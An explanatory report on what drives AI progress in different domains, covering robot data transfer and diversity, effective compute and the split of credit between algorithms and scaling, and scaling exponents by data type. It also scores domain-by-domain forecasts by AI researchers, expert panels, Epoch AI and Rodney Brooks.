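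Poor transfer holds a robot back if it succeeds in familiar conditions but fails much more often in unfamiliar ones. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but between 60% and 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It therefore fails at least twice as often, with the same model and much the same hardware. The real gap could be larger, because the training dataset is so big that Ai and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain any task is new.

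More training data helps robots handle new places and objects mainly if the data is varied. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations and tested robots in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Performance rose with the number of places and objects in the training data, but beyond a certain point extra demonstrations in the same place barely helped. Four people spent one afternoon collecting data in many places for two tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Robots trained on this data succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

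That result is much more encouraging than the 100,000-year gap, but it covers one task at a time, so a robot that has learned to unplug chargers anywhere still can't fold a towel. For learning many tasks, *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that adding a wider range of tasks helped more than adding demonstrations of each one.

Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data made the model much worse at new tasks than removing a random fifth did. Ambi's 22 years of data may make a robot extremely good at sorting parcels, but they include no cooking. This lack of variety is why they aren't equivalent to a similar number of years from homes, bakeries and workshops.

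Large, varied collections of robot data also include clumsy and failed attempts, which can make a model worse. Ai and colleagues found that this could happen when they added lower-quality laundry data to the training of an ordinary version of their model. They solved the problem by labelling each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, they instructed the model to perform at quality 5 with no mistakes, so it could learn from poor attempts without copying them. With these labels, adding the lower-quality data improved the model.

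Holson still expects that transferring skills to new conditions will take a lot of data. A different table, different lighting or a different sock can make a robot fail just after an impressive demonstration, and each step towards more general skill seems to need about ten times as much data. If so, collecting 59 years of data a year won't be enough for long.

Language may reduce the need for new recordings of movement. The model π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told only to do so, but it could follow a person's spoken steps, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train a second model to replace the person, and the robot did roughly as well. The robot needed no new recordings of arm movements, although other parts of its training data included similar appliances.

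## Scaling and algorithms compared by domain

The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 combined more data with better algorithms. In this and every other domain, the effects of scaling and algorithms are hard to separate because developers usually get more compute, more data and better methods at about the same time.

### Effective compute

The usual solution is to express better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Researchers therefore define

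$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, then after two years compute has grown 16-fold and efficiency 8-fold. Effective compute has therefore grown 128-fold, or seven doublings, three of which came from better algorithms.

Efficiency here means any progress that physical compute doesn't explain, so it usually includes better data as well as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares efficiency to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after economists count workers and machines.

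The simplest way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance and see how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an earlier study that did this and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner had halved every 16 months. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a network that labels 60% of photographs correctly and about three weeks for one that labels 88%. An early method may never reach 88%, however much compute it gets, so a demanding target makes nearly all the progress look algorithmic.

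Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula relating accuracy to compute, data and year across many networks. They divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders of improvement. Suppose an old method scores 60%, a new method alone raises that to 70%, more compute alone raises it to 66%, and both together raise it to 80%. The method adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, for an average of 12. Compute adds 8 on average, so the method gets 60% of the credit.

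### Estimates by domain

In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the gains in most comparisons and compute with 30% to 55%. More data accounted for most of the rest. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same performance about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms mattered most in the first few years after 2012, and compute mattered more later.

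For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or about 14 doublings, while physical compute grew about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. The paper's Shapley calculation attributed 60% to 95% of the progress to scaling.

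Those intervals understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author led the language study, cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

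Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. Both estimates include training after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues left out. MIRI's also measures how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. This can be much easier than getting there first, because a small model can learn from a bigger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

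Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, covered five other fields. They plotted performance against compute and calculated how much of the variation in performance a straight line could account for:

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation accounted for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
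| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The protein result is based on five systems because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers read reported their compute. The oil figure applies only after they removed the decline in success as companies used up the easy sites.

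These percentages are not comparable with the Shapley shares, and they probably overstate the role of compute. If compute and algorithms both improved steadily every year, compute alone would account for nearly all the variation, even if algorithms had produced half the improvement. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use more compute. They argue that compute causes the gains, because weather agencies test whether longer calculations improve a forecast before they buy bigger computers. These tests are convincing evidence that compute helps, but they don't show that it supplied 73% to 94% of the improvement.

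In chess, researchers can check this by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that held computer speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software, which would give hardware roughly two-thirds of the credit rather than 88%. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a calculation that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 needed hundreds of specialised chips.

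Ho and colleagues describe a similar computer-swapping experiment in optimisation, using Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware did about as well as early-2000s solvers running on 2019 hardware, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. For linear programming, used for tasks such as scheduling deliveries, hardware became about 20 times faster over two decades and algorithms about 9 times faster. For a harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers, algorithms became about 50 times faster.

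For control, the closest estimate measures practice instead of compute. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Atari games and simulated robots, in which the practice needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months.

### Scaling laws for different kinds of data

Scaling laws offer another way to compare domains, by showing how much each one gains from additional compute. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained similar networks on images, video and generated maths problems, and compared them with earlier language models. In nearly every case the error followed

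$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, C₀ is a constant, and L∞ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, such as error from random detail in a photograph. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute increases.

| Data | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
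| Language | 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million times |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 140 times |
| Maths problems | 0.17 | 32% | 59 times |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% | 38 times |

Scaling has had its most famous successes in language, even though language has the lowest exponent. One reason for the low exponent is that Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate the floor for language, so its exponent describes the total error, while the others describe only the part above the floor. If a language model's error is 3.0 and the floor is 1.9, a 10% cut in the total, to 2.7, reduces the part above the floor from 1.1 to 0.8, which is a 27% cut and about as steep as video.

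Later studies of language found steeper exponents. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted a floor of 1.9 and got 0.093. They also report 0.154 from a study that used different text and a different tokenizer. Measurement choices can therefore change the language exponent by as much as the gap between language and video in the table.

The exponent for images depends on their size. At 8 by 8 pixels, a photograph is little more than a smudge, and a fairly small network can learn almost everything there is to learn about such pictures. Once the error is close to the floor, a steep exponent makes little visible difference. If only 0.1 of the error is above a floor of 3.13, ten times the compute lowers the total from 3.23 to about 3.19. (Small gains near the floor can still be useful. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image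 generators to label photographs, bigger networks kept getting better at labelling even after their generating error had levelled off.)

Changing the scoring rule can alter the scaling exponent, even for the same models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measured performance on school maths problems and varied how many attempts each model got. The exponent rose from 0.121 to 0.375 as the number of attempts increased.

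### Robots, weather and time series

This matters most for robotics, where a steep scaling exponent has encouraged much optimism. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute. They fitted a power law to each experiment and concluded that robot performance improves notably faster with scale than performance on language tasks does.

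However, Sartor and Thompson measured task success, while the language exponents they used for comparison describe error in predicting text. Among the other studies they list, the one that measured prediction error for agents and models of their surroundings found compute exponents between 0.03 and 0.31, a range that includes every figure in the table above. The only clearly steeper exponents, between 0.45 and 0.84, came from a study that measured task success while varying the number of objects and places in the training data. Sartor and Thompson also accepted experiments with as few as three data points, which can't show whether a power law with a floor is the right curve, because that curve has three adjustable constants. Only one of the 327 papers varied compute.

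The scaling exponent may vary even within one domain. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several curves to results from models that predict the effects of a robot's movements. On held-out results, a curve whose exponent changes with compute had a half to a third of the prediction error of an ordinary power law. A forecast that assumes a fixed exponent could therefore be badly wrong at larger scales.

Other domains are at an earlier stage. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits separate power laws with floors for model size, training and compute to plan a 9-billion-parameter generator of driving videos. For weather, *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and Morozov, 2026) found predictable gains from scale, but extending its curves suggested possible limits to performance. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) found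 that the exponents differ between weather models, with Pangu gaining less than the others from extra parameters. Time series, such as records of sales or electricity use, are harder to summarise, partly because the amount of history that helps a forecast varies between datasets. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not established a shared law across the different released models.

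Estimates of how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data are similar across domains. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 for every kind of data they tried, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on twice as much data. Waymo's driving models later gave a similar exponent of 0.63. The similarity could partly come from a shared method, because a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model found that language models and their training data should grow equally fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.5.

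Researchers also disagree about why exponents differ. Some think the data determine them. Some patterns in language are very common and many are rare, and a model learns the common ones first, so each further gain requires a larger increase in scale. Domains would then differ permanently in how much they benefit from scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that exponents are largely fixed and that researchers should study the multiplicative constants.

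### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Effective compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They took a small modern model and removed its improvements one at a time. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested cut compute 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for other advances brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

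The largest saving came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. In training runs with models of different sizes, this saving grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

This happens when the new method has a steeper exponent. If error above the floor falls as C^−a for the old method and C^−b for the new one, then the saving grows as

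$$\text{saving} \propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If a is 0.07 and b is 0.10, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 4. A method that cuts compute 10-fold on a small training run would cut it about 630-fold on a run a million times larger. A researcher who assumed a constant saving would record this increase as rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented a new method.

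Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023. At that scale, the move to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Chinchilla's more even balance between model size and data contributed a further 3.7-fold, and improvements that don't depend on scale contributed 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At very small scales, the whole decade's gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold the team attributes to better hardware. Developers with small budgets have therefore probably gained much less from new algorithms than the published averages suggest.

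The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all share one further improvement, which halves the compute they need. These models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise compared with ordinary transformers.

The extrapolation is the weak part of this argument. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that they extended the curves across about five powers of ten in compute. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. Small changes in the exponents greatly change the total. An earlier version of the study put it at 6,930-fold, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses.

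### Replies in 2026

Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependence probably explains some of the measured progress but thinks better data matters too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to attribute to design changes alone. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, but cleaner and better-chosen training data could.

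Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same change in recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

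Together, the two improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han give several possible reasons, including that some of the gains appear only at larger scales. They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, because many design changes don't save compute on a small run but prevent a very large one from breaking down. Data quality may matter less at that size, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without running out of capacity.

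*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding about scale but questions what it implies for the future. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work well at a fixed size. If so, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress less than Gundlach and colleagues fear.

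### Where the credit goes

Compute probably explains most of the progress in search-based chess programs, physics-based weather forecasts, and language models up to 2023. The case for language models is stronger if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because most of the algorithmic gain would then have depended on larger training runs.

In several other domains, a new method or dataset was decisive. Image recognition improved rapidly from 2012, once researchers had both a large set of labelled photographs and the graphics cards to use it. Protein prediction depended on decades of laboratory results in a public archive, which more compute would not have replaced. In Go, compute accounts for only about half the variation in playing strength, and Thompson and colleagues point to a new search method in 2006 that sharply improved play. Weather forecasting joined this group after 2017, when Thompson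 and colleagues' data end, as networks trained on reconstructed past weather began to produce competitive forecasts with a tiny fraction of the usual compute.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the progress in video generation, driving, event forecasting or robot manipulation came from scaling and how much came from better algorithms. Waymo's and Generalist's power laws show that more data or compute helps, but not how much of the past improvement came from it. The same gap exists for reinforcement learning in language models, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

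The relative contributions of scaling and algorithms could be measured, at least for robots. A grid like Patel and Han's, which pairs recipes from seven years with data from seven years, has 49 combinations. Running 50 trials of each, at three minutes a trial, would take one robot about 120 hours per task. Getting the recipes and data would be harder, because the companies with the most of both rarely publish them.

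## Forecasts made domain by domain

Forecasts that give a separate date for each domain can show which kinds of progress people misjudge. They are a harder test than explanations of past progress, which anyone can fit to what has already happened. Researchers, forecasters and one well-known roboticist have been making such forecasts since 2016, and some can now be scored.

### What AI researchers expected

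The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal, so they were experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting.

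The 2023 survey listed 39 tasks and asked when each would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory with top-level resources could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Each person considered only four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

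Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which time ChatGPT appeared, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for 11. The average shift was one year. But of 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. Some of these delays are unavoidable, because a task that AI hasn't done by its expected date needs a later one. The surveys also kept every old question, including those about tasks AI had arguably already done, and respondents still gave future dates for them.

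The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. On the question about every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The order of the tasks is probably more reliable than the dates, since changing the question format should shift all the dates in the same direction.

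The first survey, published in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, is the easiest to score because it is the oldest:

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 (approximate) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Met early, by about 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Late, though "feasible" is disputable |
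| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Probably met early |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Disputed |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and come up with them too | 2059 | First part decades early, second part disputed |

As of February, commercial robots could fold towels but not the full range of household clothes. That task would still count as "feasible" if a well-funded laboratory could develop a robot to do it within a year, but nobody can check this until a laboratory tries.

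The song milestone is about quality, which chart position measures imperfectly because it also depends on promotion, novelty and who is singing. The running milestone is clearer. At the pace of the humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon in April, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds.

The dispute over theorems is about who chose the problems. People chose them, though OpenAI's model mostly needed only one prompt per result. Even so, researchers in 2016 were wrong by decades about when AI could do the proving, and those in 2023 did little better. They expected AI to fold laundry and imitate Taylor Swift within ten years, but to take longer to prove publishable theorems or solve the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years later.

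A list of milestones can also leave out the abilities that turn out to matter. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reprints AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, and points out that it omits programming, mathematics and image generation. The 2016 survey did better because it included questions about Python code, essays and theorems, and its main errors were in the timing.

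### Extending the trend lines to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, bases its forecasts on trends instead of opinions. It assumes that computing power will keep growing and extrapolates scores on existing benchmarks.

In software, the best model at the time solved about 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of mostly small bugs in real programs. If the trend continued, AI would solve that benchmark in 2026. In 2027 it would solve RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take people about eight hours. Both dates look reasonable now that the best model can complete software tasks that take a person a working week. They could still be slightly too early, because solving a benchmark means succeeding nearly every time.

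In mathematics, Epoch AI thought AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. It was much less sure when AI would prove substantial results by itself, but considered this plausible before 2030. It used proving a substantial new theorem as its example of a task on which bigger models had shown little improvement. About a year later, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers.

Extrapolating a trend requires some successes to start from, a weakness of the method that Epoch AI acknowledges. While every model scores close to zero, nobody can tell from the scores whether the first success is one year away or ten.

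The projections for biology and weather can't be scored yet. Epoch AI expected AI to solve a benchmark on how small molecules attach to proteins within a few years, and one on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. It expected predicting whether any two proteins interact to take longer. It also expected AI to have little effect on new medicines by 2030, because trials and approval typically take eight years and the drugs due by then are already being tested. For weather, it expected better probabilities and better warnings of rare events, rather than much longer-range forecasts. ECMWF's slow progress in forecasting beyond two weeks is consistent with that so far.

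Epoch AI also rated what might delay the use of AI in each field. Software rated well on both reliability and data, because programmers can check code quickly and generate more of it. Predicting molecules rated poorly on both, because errors are hard to spot and new data require experiments. These ratings roughly match the view that AI progresses faster where there is more data and results are easier to check.

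### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting forecasts from a panel of 339 experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

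The median expert expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which suggests the experts were too cautious. But these proofs don't show whether AI has already passed either score the experts forecast.

Experts also gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter of them below 30% and another quarter above 81%. For 2030 the figure was only 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected these answers in August and September 2025, about a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A 20% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.64, far worse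 than the 0.25 for saying 50%. One such miss proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time, but other forecasts from the panel missed in the same direction:

- **Coding.** The experts' median score for 2030 on one coding benchmark was 33%. AI reached it soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports.
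- **Long software tasks.** In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour week and its 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, AI has already passed the mark.
- **Forecasting.** Superforecasters expected AI to beat their own ForecastBench score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The best systems had roughly drawn level by July 2026, though nobody has shown that they are better.

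The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster gave 2.2% and 17.3%. The two nearly agree about 2030, despite the gap in 2027, because the forecaster's share doubles every year while the experts' grows by 40% a year. The actual 2027 share will show which starting point was more realistic.

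Forecasters in an earlier tournament showed the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. People forecast more accurately over shorter periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

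However, accuracy in short-run forecasts doesn't show whose long-run forecasts are right. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk.

### Rodney Brooks's robots

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity, published a list of predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year. The verdicts below come from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

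| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Right |
| A robot product that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Open, with no laboratory demonstration yet |
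| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

Brooks awarded the first three early because so little time was left. That seems fair, since Waymo was in 14 cities by September and would have to reach 50 by the end of next year.

But "not before 2028" is an easy prediction to get right, because it fails only if the robot arrives sooner. It would count as correct even if the robot arrived in 2090. The hands prediction is more informative because it also has a latest date. Brooks says the predictions as a whole were slightly too optimistic, which readers couldn't tell from the ticks alone.

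The most doubtful verdict is on Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area before 2032. Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, includes an entry from a year earlier in which Brooks writes that Waymo offers something that looks and feels like this, "8 years earlier than I predicted". Brooks doesn't count it as a miss because remote staff sometimes advise the cars, and because the cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop. But Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff for the 50-city prediction. Under the same rule, the 2032 prediction would look wrong or nearly wrong.

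Car and technology executives did much worse, expecting driverless cars far too soon. Brooks collected 20 of their predictions about self-driving cars, made in or before 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those has come true. One of the best-known sceptics may have made the opposite mistake, expecting a usable taxi service several years too late.

Brooks has also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Even if AI saturates the simulated RoboDojo tasks in 2027, as the current trend suggests, that wouldn't refute him.

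### Do the errors follow a pattern?

Progress in mathematics, coding and event forecasting came sooner than most experts expected, while progress in tasks such as laundry and LEGO assembly came later. Running is the exception among physical skills, and people disagree about whether driving came early or late.

In 2016 AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry 37 years before AI could prove publishable theorems. Moravec had been saying for decades that the order would be reversed. On this pair of tasks, his evolutionary view would have been much more accurate than the researchers' forecast. It does less well on running, which is far older than folding laundry and so should be harder to automate, and it gives no dates. Erdil's 2024 ordering has also held up, but the trend was easy to see by then.

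The view based on data and checking gets all three right, because a computer can check a proof, a simulated robot can fall a million times at almost no cost, and cloth is hard to simulate. But it would have led people to expect slow progress in forecasting events, where feedback takes months. Language models may have improved at forecasting mainly because they got better at reading and reasoning in general. Wei published verifier's law in 2025, when AI was already progressing fast in mathematics, so it deserves less credit for that case than a forecast from 2016 would.

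Someone who believed that AI progress reflects one general capability would have correctly expected more from mathematics and coding than the experts did, but would probably also have mistakenly expected laundry to improve along with them. MIT FutureTech's projection for 2030 avoids this problem because it covers only written work.

A forecaster who had combined the second and third views in 2016 would probably have ranked these milestones more accurately than the survey did. But the forecaster could not have predicted the years from either view, and half a dozen milestones are too few to show which view is better.

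### Jobs that need several abilities

Separate forecasts are hard to combine when a job needs several abilities at once. Suppose a hotel wants a robot to clean rooms. By 2030 there is a 90% chance that robots will see well enough, an 80% chance that they will plan well enough and a 40% chance that they will handle objects well enough. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is

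$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.288$$

or about 29%. If they move together as closely as possible, then handling arrives only in futures where the other two have arrived as well, and the chance is 40%. It can't be higher, because the robot always needs the least likely ability.

The truth is probably in between, since all three depend partly on the same chips, money and research. Suppose fast and slow progress in AI generally are equally likely. In the fast case, seeing and planning are certain and handling has a 70% chance. In the slow case, the chances are 80%, 60% and 10%. These average to the original 90%, 80% and 40%. The chance of all three is 70% in the fast case and about 5% in the slow one, or 37% overall.

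With three abilities, correlation matters less than the forecast for handling, but correlation matters far more for jobs that need many abilities. If a job needs ten, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is 35% if they are independent and up to 90% if they move together. Forecasts about automating a whole occupation therefore depend on an assumption about correlation, which forecasters rarely state.

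Broad scenarios can make the same assumption without stating it. The panel's experts considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI makes major advances in several fields. On average, they estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew a correction on this point, because the figure is not the probability that every part of the scenario will come true.

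Forecasters' beliefs about different measures of AI tend to be correlated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Someone who was too cautious about mathematics may therefore be too cautious about other domains.

It is less clear how closely the domains themselves advance together. AI progressed in mathematics decades earlier than forecast but in laundry later than forecast, which suggests that progress in the two was only loosely connected for most of the past ten years. The connection may be getting stronger now that general language models can direct robot arms. If it is, the hotel should put its chances nearer 40% than 29%, and further large improvements in language models should also make it more optimistic about the handling.
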